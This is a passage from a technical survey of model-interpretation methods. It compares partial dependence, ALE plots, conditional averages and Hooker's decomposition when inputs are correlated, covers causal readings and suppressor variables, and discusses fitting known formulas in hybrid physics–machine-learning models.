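| 0 to 1 | (0,0) and (1,1) | 1 − 0 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
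| 1 to 2 | (2,2) | 8 − 5 = 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 to 3 | (3,3) | 15 − 11 = 4 | 4 | 8.5 |

This takes eight predictions, two per row, while the PD takes 16. The next table shows all three curves relative to their values at x₁ = 0.

| x₁ | Conditional average | ALE | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

All three columns describe the same model correctly, but they measure different effects. The model predicts 15 more for the case with x₁ = 3 than for the case with x₁ = 0, partly because x₂ is also higher. If x₁ rose from 0 to 3 in every row while x₂ stayed as it was, the average prediction would rise by 7.5, which is the PD result. The ALE result, 8.5, is the sum of three steps, each averaged over the rows already in that interval. A row's prediction rises by 1 + x₂ for each unit of x₁. PD uses the mean of this slope over all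 rows, 2.5, at every step, whereas ALE uses 1.5, then 3, then 4.

Part of the 8.5 comes from the coarse intervals, because the rows at 2 and 3 lie at the upper edges of their intervals. With narrow intervals and many rows spread evenly along the diagonal, the ALE curve would be x₁ + x₁²/2, which reaches 7.5 at x₁ = 3, the same endpoint as the PD, but has a different shape. Wide intervals also bring back some extrapolation, since they move each row further from its observed value. Narrow intervals hold few rows, so their averages are noisy. Simulations by Heiß and colleagues showed that this noise can be serious in small samples.

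Apley and Zhu recommend reading an ALE curve as a sum of local effects, each measured on different cases. They warn against reading it as the effect of moving one input across its whole range while the others stay fixed. If the inputs are strongly correlated, such a move produces combinations unlike any in the data, so the data can't confirm what the outcome would be. For an additive function, adding the local effects gives the right component, although that component may only hold for combinations like those in the data.

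### Apley and Zhu's examples

In Apley and Zhu's simulations with the outcome x₁ + x₂², the ALE curves of the tree and the neural networks were close to the true effects, a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. The tree's M-plots for the two inputs were nearly identical because x₁ and x₂ are almost equal in these data, so both conditional averages follow roughly x + x².

Their real example predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 17,393 hours of calendar and weather data. They fitted a neural network with 11 inputs, which explained about 90% of the variance in cross-validation. Several inputs were strongly correlated, including temperature and "feeling temperature", which also accounts for humidity and wind. The ALE curve for feeling temperature rose until about 26 degrees Celsius and then fell. The PD curve for the same network kept rising, even above 40 degrees.

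Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because few people want to cycle in extreme heat, and they attribute the difference to extrapolation. Nobody knows the true curve, so common sense is the only check on that preference. The proofs for additive functions show that if the network were a sum of a term for feeling temperature and a term for everything else, its PD and ALE curves would have the same shape, however strong the correlation. The curves differ in shape, so the network must contain interactions involving feeling temperature. The two curves alone cannot show whether those interactions are real or an artefact of predicting where there were no data.

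ALE extends to pairs of inputs by dividing the plane into cells and taking differences of differences across each cell's corners. Accumulating these and subtracting the single-input effects leaves the interaction. The interaction between hour of the day and weather ranged from about −50 to +60 rentals, nearly as wide a range as weather's main effect. Bad weather reduced rentals most during the rush hours. When inputs are correlated, many cells contain no rows, so two-input effects are harder to estimate than single-input ones.

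ALE needs 2n predictions for one input and 4n for a pair, regardless of the number of intervals, whereas computing PD directly needs Kn and K²n. On a laptop with K = 100, each ALE curve or surface took under a second, while a PD curve took about 5 seconds and a PD surface 8 minutes. For inputs with unordered categories, such as country, the analyst must first choose an order, because ALE takes differences between neighbouring values.

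### Interactions between correlated inputs

When f is a product, f_S(x_S) · f_C(x_C), PD recovers the shape of f_S even if the inputs are correlated, but ALE generally does not. The slope of the product in x_S is f_S′(x_S) · f_C(x_C), so the ALE curve accumulates f_S′(z) · E[f_C(X_C) | X_S = z]. The expectation is constant if the inputs are independent, but it usually changes with z if they are correlated, which distorts the shape.

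For f = x₁x₂, with standard normal inputs and a correlation of ρ, the ALE curve for x₁ is ½ρ(x₁² − 1), while the PD is zero. Apley and Zhu derived this result and defended it. The slope in x₁ is x₂, and if ρ is large and positive, x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁, so typical cases have the slopes of a parabola. They argue that the parabola may be more revealing than a flat line, but they also call the debate "largely academic", because nobody should interpret single-input effects alone when interactions are strong.

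Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers this a serious defect. Grömping's example is the function

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂,

where x₁ has mean 10 and variance 4, x₂ has mean 50 and variance 25, and both are normal. For any given x₁, f is a straight line in x₂ with slope −0.5 + 0.1x₁. The PD for x₂ is a straight line too, 210 + 0.5x₂, at any correlation. The ALE curve is 2.3x₂ − 0.018x₂² plus a constant at a correlation of −0.9, and −1.3x₂ + 0.018x₂² plus a constant at 0.9. The table gives the slopes of the three curves, calculated from Grömping's formulas.

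| Curve for x₂ | Correlation | Slope at x₂ = 40 | Slope at x₂ = 50 | Slope at x₂ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | any | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ALE | −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| ALE | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Conditional average | −0.9 | −0.94 | −1.66 | −2.38 |
| Conditional average | 0.9 | 1.94 | 2.66 | 3.38 |

The ALE slope of 0.86 is a correct average for the cases near x₂ = 40. At a correlation of −0.9, their mean x₁ is 13.6, and −0.5 + 0.1 · 13.6 = 0.86. But the ALE curve bends even though every individual curve is straight, and the direction of the bend depends on the sign of the correlation. Grömping traces this to conditional averaging, which also causes the problem with M-plots. ALE averages the slope conditionally, so its curve picks up changes in x₁ that affect the slope, just as an M-plot picks up changes in x₁ that affect the prediction. Grömping rejects Apley and Zhu's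 defence because the same reasoning would justify M-plots. A further consequence is that ALE interaction plots leave out the part of the interaction already assigned to the single inputs.

*Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) describes ALE values as unaffected by interactions, which contradicts both Grömping's formulas and Apley and Zhu's result for x₁x₂.

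ALE did better in Grömping's tests with random forests. With 2,000 simulated cases and a correlation of −0.9, a forest with one randomly chosen candidate input at each split explained 95.3% of the variance, but its mean squared error over a grid covering the whole input space was 336, four times as large as with uncorrelated inputs. The PD curve for x₂ was almost flat, while the ALE curve rose at roughly the correct rate in the middle of the range and fell slightly towards the ends. Grömping accepts that ALE's defect seems less pronounced in such models, presumably because they miss much of the interaction in the empty corners, but doubts that ALE reliably estimates something reasonable.

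The objection is correct if the aim is to recover a component that multiplies a function of correlated inputs, because PD would recover it from a perfect model and ALE would not. But with a flexible model fitted to correlated data, the extrapolation error in PD may be much larger than the distortion in ALE, as it was in this forest.

Grömping also found that shuffling the selected input among the rows before computing ALE avoids the distortion. Shuffling breaks the input's correlation with the remaining inputs, so the result approximates the PD with less computation. However, shuffling also brings back the unlikely combinations of inputs.

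### Averaging within subgroups

Instead of taking differences, an analyst can compute ordinary PDs within groups of similar cases. Christoph Molnar and colleagues developed a version called the conditional subgroup approach, which aims to find groups within which the selected input is nearly independent of the remaining inputs. A decision tree that predicts x_S from x_C can form these groups, since cases in the same leaf have similar distributions of x_S. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out that the results have an ordinary marginal interpretation within each group. The analyst draws each group's curve only over the values of x_S that occur in that group, which requires much less extrapolation.

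The result of Chèze and colleagues for averages over a fixed distribution implies that, if the function is additive, each group's curve is f_S plus a constant. The constants differ between groups, so the curves must be aligned before they are averaged. For −0.5x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, every group's curve has a slope of −0.5, but the curves for groups with high x₂ are higher and further to the right. Averaging whichever curves exist at each x₁ without aligning them would produce a line that tends to rise. Grömping makes this point about ICE curves restricted to realistic values, whose average moves towards the M-plot. Aligning the curves works only if the x₁ ranges of neighbouring groups overlap.

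Removing the dependence can take many groups. If two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and the cases are split into quarters by x₂, the correlation falls to about 0.37 in each of the middle quarters but only to 0.71 in the outer ones. With ten equal groups, it is still about 0.65 in the highest and lowest. More groups leave fewer rows for each curve, and *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) lists the need for enough data in every subgroup as an obstacle. The approach also requires data that can be separated into suitable groups, which is difficult if x_S depends smoothly on dozens of inputs.

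Grömping recommends a simpler version, the stratified PD plot, in which the analyst chooses one strongly correlated input and divides the cases by its quantiles. Grömping fitted a forest to data on 392 car models to predict fuel economy from seven inputs, including engine displacement and horsepower, which had a correlation of 0.90. When the cars were divided into fifths by horsepower, predicted fuel economy fell steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. A single PD or ALE curve for displacement would have hidden this interaction.

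### Regional effects

Groups can also be chosen to reduce interactions. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Julia Herbinger and colleagues, 2023) describes GADGET, a method that splits the input space into regions where an input's effect varies as little as possible from case to case. For PD, it centres each ICE curve on its own mean, so that only differences in shape count, and searches for splits that make the curves within each region more alike. For ALE, it compares the local differences instead. The plots show one curve per region and indicate how much variation remains.

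In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the slope of x₂ was −5 or +5 depending on the sign of x₃, so a single split at x₃ = 0 would remove the interaction. The function is additive in each half, and the regional PDs of a perfect model would have slopes of −5 and +5 instead of a flat average. No finite number of splits completely removes the interaction in a function such as x₁x₂. If x₂ is standard normal, splitting at x₂ = 0 gives regional PDs for x₁ with slopes of about −0.8 and +0.8, but the slope of x₁ still varies with x₂ within each half.

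Searching for splits adds computation, and each region has fewer rows than the full dataset. Regions without interactions may still contain correlated inputs. A regional PD then still extrapolates, though over a smaller area, while a regional ALE curve stays near the data. If the model has a spurious interaction in an area without data, a PD-based search could split the data because of it.

### Hooker's decomposition

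In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed dividing the whole function into main effects and interactions at once, giving each combination of inputs a weight equal to its joint density. Predictions in empty regions then carry almost no weight. For two inputs, the decomposition is

f̂ = g₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₁₂(x₁, x₂),

where g₁ and g₂ have mean zero and the interaction g₁₂ is uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone. This means that g₁₂ averages zero at each value of x₁ and at each value of x₂. Taking the conditional average given x₁ on both sides and rearranging gives

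g₁(x₁) = E[f̂ | x₁] − g₀ − E[g₂(X₂) | x₁].

The main effect of x₁ is thus the M-plot minus a constant and the part due to x₂. Swapping the inputs gives the equation for g₂, and the two equations must be solved together. With two inputs, these are the equations that backfitting solves.

For f̂ = −0.5x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional averages have slopes of 0.4 for x₁ and 0.55 for x₂. If the main effects are b₁x₁ and b₂x₂, then

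b₁ + 0.9b₂ = 0.4,

0.9b₁ + b₂ = 0.55.

The solution gives the correct values, b₁ = −0.5 and b₂ = 1. In general, if f̂ is additive, its centred components satisfy the conditions with g₁₂ = 0, so the decomposition returns them. It does not require g₁ and g₂ to be uncorrelated. Apley and Zhu point out that if it did, it could not return both x₁ and x₂ from x₁ + x₂ when the inputs are correlated.

Strong correlation makes the solution sensitive to error. In this example, b₁ = (0.4 − 0.9 · 0.55)/0.19, so an error of 0.02 in the first slope changes b₁ by about 0.1. On the four-row data, the decomposition is not unique, because every function of x₁ is also a function of x₂.

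When the function has interactions, Hooker's main effects depend on the correlation between inputs, as ALE's do. For x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.8, the main effect of x₁ is 0.49(x₁² − 1) under Hooker's method, 0.4(x₁² − 1) under ALE and zero under PD. Grömping's objection therefore also applies to Hooker's method if the aim is to recover a factor in a product.

The method's main drawback is that it is hard to compute. Apley and Zhu note that it requires estimating the joint density, which is difficult with many inputs, and solving one large system of equations for all the components. Later methods simplified the solution, sometimes by restricting the components to polynomials or splines. An ALE curve needs no density estimate, and an analyst can compute it for one input at a time.

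### Moving correlated inputs together

When dozens of inputs are closely related, an analyst may care more about their joint effect than about each one separately. Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, computes PD or ALE curves along new axes that combine several inputs, without refitting the model. These axes are usually principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the inputs, ordered by how much of the inputs' variance they capture. Brenning applied this method to a random forest that used 46 inputs to detect rock glaciers in the Chilean Andes. Forty of the inputs described the texture of satellite images, and half of those had a correlation of at least 0.92 with another input. Three ALE curves along principal components covered 71.6% of the variance in the inputs, whereas plotting each input separately would take 46 curves.

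A curve along a principal component shows how the prediction changes when several inputs change together. For the function −0.5x₁ + x₂, increasing both inputs by 1 raises the prediction by 0.5, and data with strongly correlated inputs contain plenty of information about that combined effect. But the curve does not give the component for x₁, which is −0.5x₁.

Brenning also proposes keeping x₁ as an axis and replacing every other input with the part of it that is uncorrelated with x₁. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the new input is w = x₂ − 0.9x₁. The model becomes −0.5x₁ + (w + 0.9x₁) = 0.4x₁ + w, so the PD for x₁ has a slope of +0.4. Holding w fixed makes x₂ move with x₁, so the slope includes the same contribution from x₂ as in the M-plot.

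## Whether averaging over impossible cases is a mistake

ALE and the other methods above avoid unlikely combinations of inputs, which implies that partial dependence (PD) is flawed because it includes them. Some researchers disagree and hold that PD uses the right average and that the conditional average is flawed.

### The argument against partial dependence

Hooker and Mentch argue that when inputs are dependent, PD averages predictions at combinations of inputs that do not occur. The learner had no data for those combinations, so the curve partly shows how the learner happens to extrapolate. In their example, a model uses both gender and pregnancy, so measuring the effect of pregnancy requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

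Combinations missing from the data may be impossible or just rare. No 20-year-old has 30 years of work experience, so such people have no mean outcome, and the partial dependence of the true function is undefined unless the analyst assumes a formula that extends to them. An adult who is 150 cm tall and weighs 110 kg is unusual but can exist, so the true function has a value there, and the only difficulty is estimating it.

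A lack of nearby data does little harm if the learner extrapolates correctly, as least squares does when the true function is linear. Hooker and Mentch therefore argue that PD misleads only when a flexible learner is trained on correlated inputs, though they add that this is very common. Neither the definition of PD nor the proofs for sums and products assumes that the inputs are independent. Independence just makes the PD of the true function easier to estimate. Practical advice often treats it as a requirement, however. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, states that PD relies on the assumption of independent inputs.

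The curve reflects the learner's extrapolation, but whether this matters depends on what the curve is for. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou separate two issues in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the later version of their 2019 paper. One is whether to summarise a known function by varying one input independently of the others, which they say depends on the application. The other is the error from using a fitted model in place of the true function, which they consider at least as important. They distinguish their aim from a "model audit", which treats the model as fixed and only summarises its behaviour, so their main objection is to using PD to estimate something beyond the model.

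### Setting an input and observing it

The best-known defence of marginal averaging is causal. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that an input's contribution to a model's output is the effect of setting that input. Observing an input's value also tells us something about the inputs correlated with it, whereas setting the value does not.

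Janzing and colleagues give the example of the model f̂ = x₁, with two inputs that are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The model ignores x₂, so the PD for x₂ is flat at 0.5, but the conditional average for x₂ rises from 0 to 1. For the case (1,1), the prediction is 0.5 above the mean. Shapley values built from conditional averages give 0.25 of this to each input, while those built from PDs give 0.5 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Janzing and colleagues were responding to SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, whose designers had justified marginal averages as a convenient approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal average the correct quantity and warn against trying to bring it closer to the conditional one.

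This can happen even when the inputs are not exact copies. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports a simulation with normally distributed inputs in which an input that the function did not use had a conditional importance of 1.28 and a marginal importance of exactly zero.

The defence requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program, and those numbers cause the output regardless of how the real characteristics affect one another. If we set the entries x_S to a and leave the rest as they occur, the average output is E[f̂(a, X_C)], which is the PD.

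*Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* (Zhao, 2024) gives an example of why that separation matters. Two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns x₂. Changing only the entry for x₁ doesn't change the output. But if x₂ is produced in the world by multiplying x₁ by another random sign, changing a person's actual x₁ would flip x₂ and therefore the output. The statistician Joshua Loftus similarly distinguishes what a model does with an input from how the model depends on that input, including through other inputs.

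Janzing and colleagues show that PD correctly describes edits to a single entry, but users may want to know how the model behaves on real cases. The model in the earlier example adds 10 to its prediction only where x₁ is low and x₂ is high, a combination no real case has. The resulting jump in the PD accurately reflects the program, but the added 10 affects nobody. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats actual applicants would do better with a method that stays near the data.

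### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that which average to use depends on the purpose. Like Janzing and colleagues, they compare Shapley values built from the two averages, and give an example in favor of each.

One test supporting the marginal average used a logistic regression, fitted to data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, to predict whether borrowers would default. Each applicant's inputs were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten of them were replaced, one at a time, with the mean. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal rather than conditional averages. This result follows almost directly from algebra. The model is linear in the log odds of default, so replacing an input with its mean lowers the log odds by exactly the input's marginal Shapley value, β(x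 − mean), and no other ranking could do better on this test. The test also measures only the predicted risk, and a real applicant who raised their income might change several other entries too.

Chen and colleagues found evidence in favour of the conditional average. They took measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, and ranked the genes. Ranking by the conditional average identified more of the 40 genes than ranking by the marginal average. They conclude that a biologist who cares more about the world than about one particular model should spread credit among correlated genes.

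However, this experiment does not show that the conditional average is the right target. The true function is a sum, so its PDs would slope for the 40 genes and be flat for the other 960, while its conditional averages would also slope for genes that were only correlated with the 40. The marginal ranking did worse because the lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional averaging partly made up for that. Chen and colleagues' follow-up supports this explanation. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty and so shares effects among correlated genes, the marginal ranking found more of the true genes and performed similarly to the conditional ranking. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional averages took six hours.

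Conditional averages have a clearer advantage when the question is about a variable that the model leaves out. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 participants in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so its marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with the model's inputs. They point out that the same calculation could reveal indirect reliance on a sensitive characteristic. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion, requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected characteristic such as race. If a lender leaves race out of the model, the PD for race is flat whether or not the predictions meet that criterion.

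*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that switching from marginal to conditional sampling moderately changed the ranking of inputs. Agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was about 0.8 for insurance data and 0.47 to 0.58 for California housing data. The largest changes were for strongly correlated inputs such as latitude and longitude. In a simulation with correlated inputs and a known answer, marginal sampling identified the relevant pair of inputs more accurately than conditional sampling.

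### Partial dependence as a causal effect

PD can also describe what would happen in the world if someone changed an input there, although this takes stronger assumptions. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that PD has the same form as the back-door adjustment formula, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 to calculate causal effects from observational data:

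E[y | do(x_S = a)] = ∫ E[y | x_S = a, x_C] p(x_C) dx_C.

The left side is the mean outcome if someone set x_S to a for the whole population. The expectation inside the integral is the true function f(a, x_C), so the right side is the partial dependence of f.

The formula holds if the remaining inputs account for every common cause of x_S and y, and if x_S does not affect any of those inputs. When a fitted model f̂ is used in the formula, it must also be accurate at every combination of input values in the average.

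Zhao and Hastie apply this to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that pollution does not affect the other inputs, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that these inputs capture all confounding. The PDs from three kinds of tree ensemble suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from confounding that the inputs miss.

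#### Inputs that carry part of the effect

The causal reading fails if x_S affects one of the remaining inputs, called a mediator, because PD holds that input fixed. In the Boston data, houses further from the main employment centres cost more on average, but the ICE curves slope the other way. With other inputs such as crime rate and number of rooms held fixed, the model predicts higher prices closer to the jobs, mainly at very short distances. Zhao and Hastie suggest that distance raises prices indirectly, for instance because crime is lower in the suburbs. They assume that none of the other inputs affects location, so they estimate its total effect with the conditional average, whereas PD shows only the direct effect.

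The data alone cannot show which case applies. Suppose the function −0.5x₁ + x₂ describes how the inputs produce the outcome, and both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The correlation could arise in several ways.

| Source of the correlation | Total effect of raising x₁ by 1 | PD slope | Slope of the conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ affects x₁ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
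| A hidden cause affects both | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| x₁ affects x₂ | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

If x₁ affects x₂, raising x₁ by 1 also raises x₂ by 0.9, so the total effect is −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4. The conditional average then gives the total effect, though its slope looked like an error in the earlier discussion of this function.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows how to calculate total effects on a model's predictions when there are mediators. The analyst supplies a causal model of the inputs, sets x_S within it, lets the other inputs change in response, and averages the predictions. Other versions of the plot hold some inputs fixed or isolate the indirect effect. Errors in the causal model can make the curves wrong.

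#### Overlap

When inputs are correlated, the requirement that f̂ be accurate at every point in the average may fail. The corresponding condition in causal inference, called overlap or positivity, is that each value of x_S must be possible at every value of x_C in the average. If doctors gave a drug only to severely ill patients, we could not learn its effect on mild cases, however much data we collected. Zhao connects this condition directly to the extrapolation problem in PD.

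Jointly normal inputs with a correlation of 0.9 formally satisfy the condition, but some combinations are so rare that even a very large sample is unlikely to contain them. The analyst therefore needs to check how much data supports each part of the average. Learners may disagree where data are sparse, though noise can also make them disagree. When Zhao and Hastie modelled the fuel economy of 398 cars with three learners, all three PDs showed a small effect of acceleration, but their trends differed.

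A randomised experiment removes both the dispute over averaging and the overlap problem. If the experimenter assigns x_S at random, it is independent of everything measured beforehand, so the marginal and conditional averages coincide. Each value is also assigned to all kinds of cases. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove in *Null importance* that a randomised input has no causal effect on the outcome if and only if it has no statistical association with it.

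### Suppressor variables

PD can slope even for an input that has no relation to the outcome, without any extrapolation error. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example in which the outcome z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η,

where η is noise unrelated to z. One could think of two microphones, one that records a signal plus background hum and one that records only the hum. On its own, x₂ predicts z no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly, so the best predictor uses both inputs. The PD of this predictor for x₂ has a slope of −1, while the conditional average is flat. An input like x₂, which improves predictions only by cancelling noise in another input, is called a suppressor variable.

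In their more general version, the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear rule weights the inputs in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, and these weights set the slopes of the PDs. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and c = 0.8, the scaled weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor's PD is slightly steeper than that of the input that carries the signal.

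Wilming and colleagues propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. PD fails this test, while the conditional average passes. However, Shapley values built from conditional averages are also nonzero for the suppressor, so conditional averaging does not fully solve the problem. Their analysis covers only a linear problem without interactions.

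The slope is a property of both the model and the true function. Among cases with the same x₁, a higher x₂ means more of x₁ is hum, so the signal is weaker. But it would be wrong to conclude that x₂ influences z. The slope cannot be read causally here because the hum affects x₁, one of the remaining inputs. More hum would raise both inputs equally and leave x₁ − x₂ unchanged.

A standard based on association would also discard inputs that have an effect. In an example from *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), the function is 5x₁ − 3x₂, and the two inputs are each 0 or 1 equally often and agree in 80% of cases. The conditional average for x₂ is 1 at both values, but the PD falls by 3 as x₂ goes from 0 to 1.

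The same numbers work as a medical example if we multiply the function by ten, add 35 and read the result as a percentage risk of death. Let x₁ be severe illness and x₂ a drug that doctors give mostly to severely ill patients.

| | Mild illness | Severe illness | Conditional average | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 35% | 85% | 45% | 60% |
| Drug | 5% | 55% | 45% | 30% |

The drug lowers everyone's risk of death by 30 percentage points, yet treated and untreated patients die equally often. If severity is the only common cause of treatment and death, the PD gives the correct effect. The hum and the drug both have a sloping PD and no association with the outcome. Only by knowing how the data arose can we tell that the drug affects the outcome and the hum doesn't.

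### Which quantity is wanted

Much of the dispute comes from people using "effect" or "importance" for different quantities. Raskutti and colleagues list several senses in which an input can be irrelevant: the function may ignore it, it may have no association with the outcome, it may not make predictions more accurate, or changing it may not affect the outcome. Body mass index was irrelevant in the first sense, but related to the predictions. The hum has no effect on the outcome, but makes the predictions more accurate.

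The PD of f̂ shows how the model's output changes on average when one input is changed, while the conditional average shows how predictions differ between actual cases. Neither interpretation requires the model to extrapolate well.

People who want a component of an additive function, or a causal effect under the back-door conditions, should average f over the marginal distribution. Janzing and colleagues' defence doesn't help them, because it concerns the output of f̂ rather than f. They still need to know whether f̂ is close to f at the input combinations in the average, which is the question Hooker and Mentch raise. In the simulations by Heiß and colleagues, it was close enough for the tuned spline model but not for tuned XGBoost.

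An analyst can sometimes avoid choosing between the averages by splitting the data. *GRANITE* (2026) compares PDs and conditional averages for temperature and humidity and finds large gaps at low and high values. Once the data are split by hour and temperature, the two kinds of curve nearly coincide within each region, so the PDs there no longer depend much on unlikely combinations of inputs.

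## Fitting a known formula to partial dependence values

A scientist may know the formula for one component of the true function, for instance from a physical law, but not the values of its parameters. Claes and colleagues (2025) estimate those parameters by fitting the formula to the partial dependence (PD) values of a flexible model. This gives the right parameters if the PD equals the component plus a constant, even when the inputs are correlated, but usually gives wrong ones if correlation has biased the PD.

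### The hybrid additive problem

The method assumes data of the form

y = g(x_S; θ) + r(x) + noise,

where g is a known formula with unknown parameters θ, and r is an unknown remainder. A hybrid additive model estimates θ, replaces r with a flexible learned term such as a neural network or a tree ensemble, and adds the two. For a swinging pendulum, physics gives the pull of gravity as a coefficient times the sine of the angle, and the learned term can account for friction. *Integrating Physics and Data-Driven Approaches* (2025) describes a similar model for the power output of wind turbines, which adds a learned correction to a physical model.

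Claes and colleagues want accurate predictions, but they also want an accurate formula because experts care about its parameters, so they measure two mean squared errors. The prediction error compares the whole model's predictions with y. The formula error compares the fitted formula with the true component, which is known only in simulations.

A low prediction error does not guarantee a low formula error. For example, if f = −0.5x₀ + x₁ and the formula is bx₀, then adding the remainder (−0.5 − b)x₀ + x₁ gives f for any b. Models with b = −0.5, b = 0.6 and b = 50 can therefore all predict equally well.

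Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, describes this problem in general terms using the "profile loss", which is the lowest loss that the learned term can reach for a given θ. If the learned term is flexible enough, the profile loss is about equally low for every θ, so minimising it does not determine θ. Takeishi's experiments show that choosing between hybrid models by their prediction error can favour the wrong parameters. With measurements from a wind tunnel, two training methods had prediction errors of 53.1 and 52.8, but their estimates of a physical parameter were off by 0.70 and 0.04 from a published reference value. On a simulated pendulum, the method with the most accurate parameter had the worst predictions, with an error of 0.43 compared with 0.08 to 0.09 for the others.

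Environmental scientists call the same problem equifinality. For example, water evaporates from land through plants, from the soil and from wet leaves. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) points out that a network trained only on the total can divide it among these three sources in many ways. The formula may even lose all its influence. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) identifies broad classes of hybrid models that are theoretically equivalent to a neural network with no formula.

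*Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) distinguishes between structural ambiguity, which comes from the form of the model, and practical ambiguity, which comes from limited and noisy data. The ambiguity in b is structural, so removing it requires a further assumption rather than more data.

### Three assumptions

Claes and colleagues discuss three assumptions.

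1. Additivity: the true function is f_S(x_S) + r(x), where f_S is the formula with the correct parameters.
2. Disjoint inputs: r uses only the remaining inputs, x_C.
3. Independence: x_S and x_C are independent.

Additivity alone rules out almost no formulas, because r can be whatever is left after subtracting the formula. Requiring the formula and r to use different inputs narrows the choice. In the linear example, the remainder (−0.5 − b)x₀ + x₁ doesn't depend on x₀ only if b = −0.5. Together, the two assumptions determine the component up to a constant, as long as neither input determines the other. The inputs don't have to be independent, but some training methods give the wrong answer when they aren't.

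If the analyst is confident that the inputs are disjoint, they can withhold x_S from the learned term, which Claes and colleagues call filtering. The learned term then cannot use x_S to absorb errors in the formula, but it can still absorb some of them through inputs correlated with x_S.

### Sequential, alternating and joint training

Sequential training fits the formula plus a constant to y, then fits the flexible model to the residuals. With unlimited data and disjoint inputs, the first step fits the formula to the mean outcome at each value of x_S, which is f_S(x_S) + E[f_C(X_C) | x_S]. If the inputs are independent, the expectation does not depend on x_S, so the constant absorbs it and the formula is correct. In the linear example, the inputs are correlated, so b is 0.625, the slope of the conditional average calculated earlier, instead of −0.5. Even with independent inputs, f_C acts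 as extra noise in the first step, so estimates from small samples are less precise.

Fixing the formula first can help preserve its role when a learned correction is added. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026) warns that training can produce a hybrid model whose predictions depend only on the learned part. To prevent this, it proposes determining the physical parameters first, using simulated data if necessary, and freezing them before training the correction.

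Alternating training comes from *Constrained Physical-Statistics Models for Dynamical System Identification and Prediction* (Donà and colleagues, 2022), which notes that ordinary supervised training allows infinitely many decompositions. The version that Claes and colleagues tested starts from the sequential fit of the formula. It then alternates between updating the learned term on the formula's residuals and updating the formula by one epoch of gradient descent (one pass through the data). The learned term's update is also one epoch if it is a network, but a complete refit if it is a tree ensemble.

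Without filtering, alternating training may never correct a bad initial value of b. If b starts at 0.625, the learned term can fit the remainder, −1.125x₀ + x₁. The total is then correct, so there is no error left to change b. With filtering, the learned term can use only x₁, so it cannot fit the missing −1.125x₀, and the procedure works much like backfitting.

Joint training, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2021 as APHYNITY, updates the formula and the learned term at the same time. It penalizes the size of the learned term so that the formula explains as much as possible. Both parts are trained by gradient descent, so the method does not work with ordinary tree ensembles. Gallinari (2024) states in *Physics-aware Deep Learning* that a smallest learned term exists if the formula's family contains a closest member to any target function, and that it is unique if there is always exactly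 one such member.

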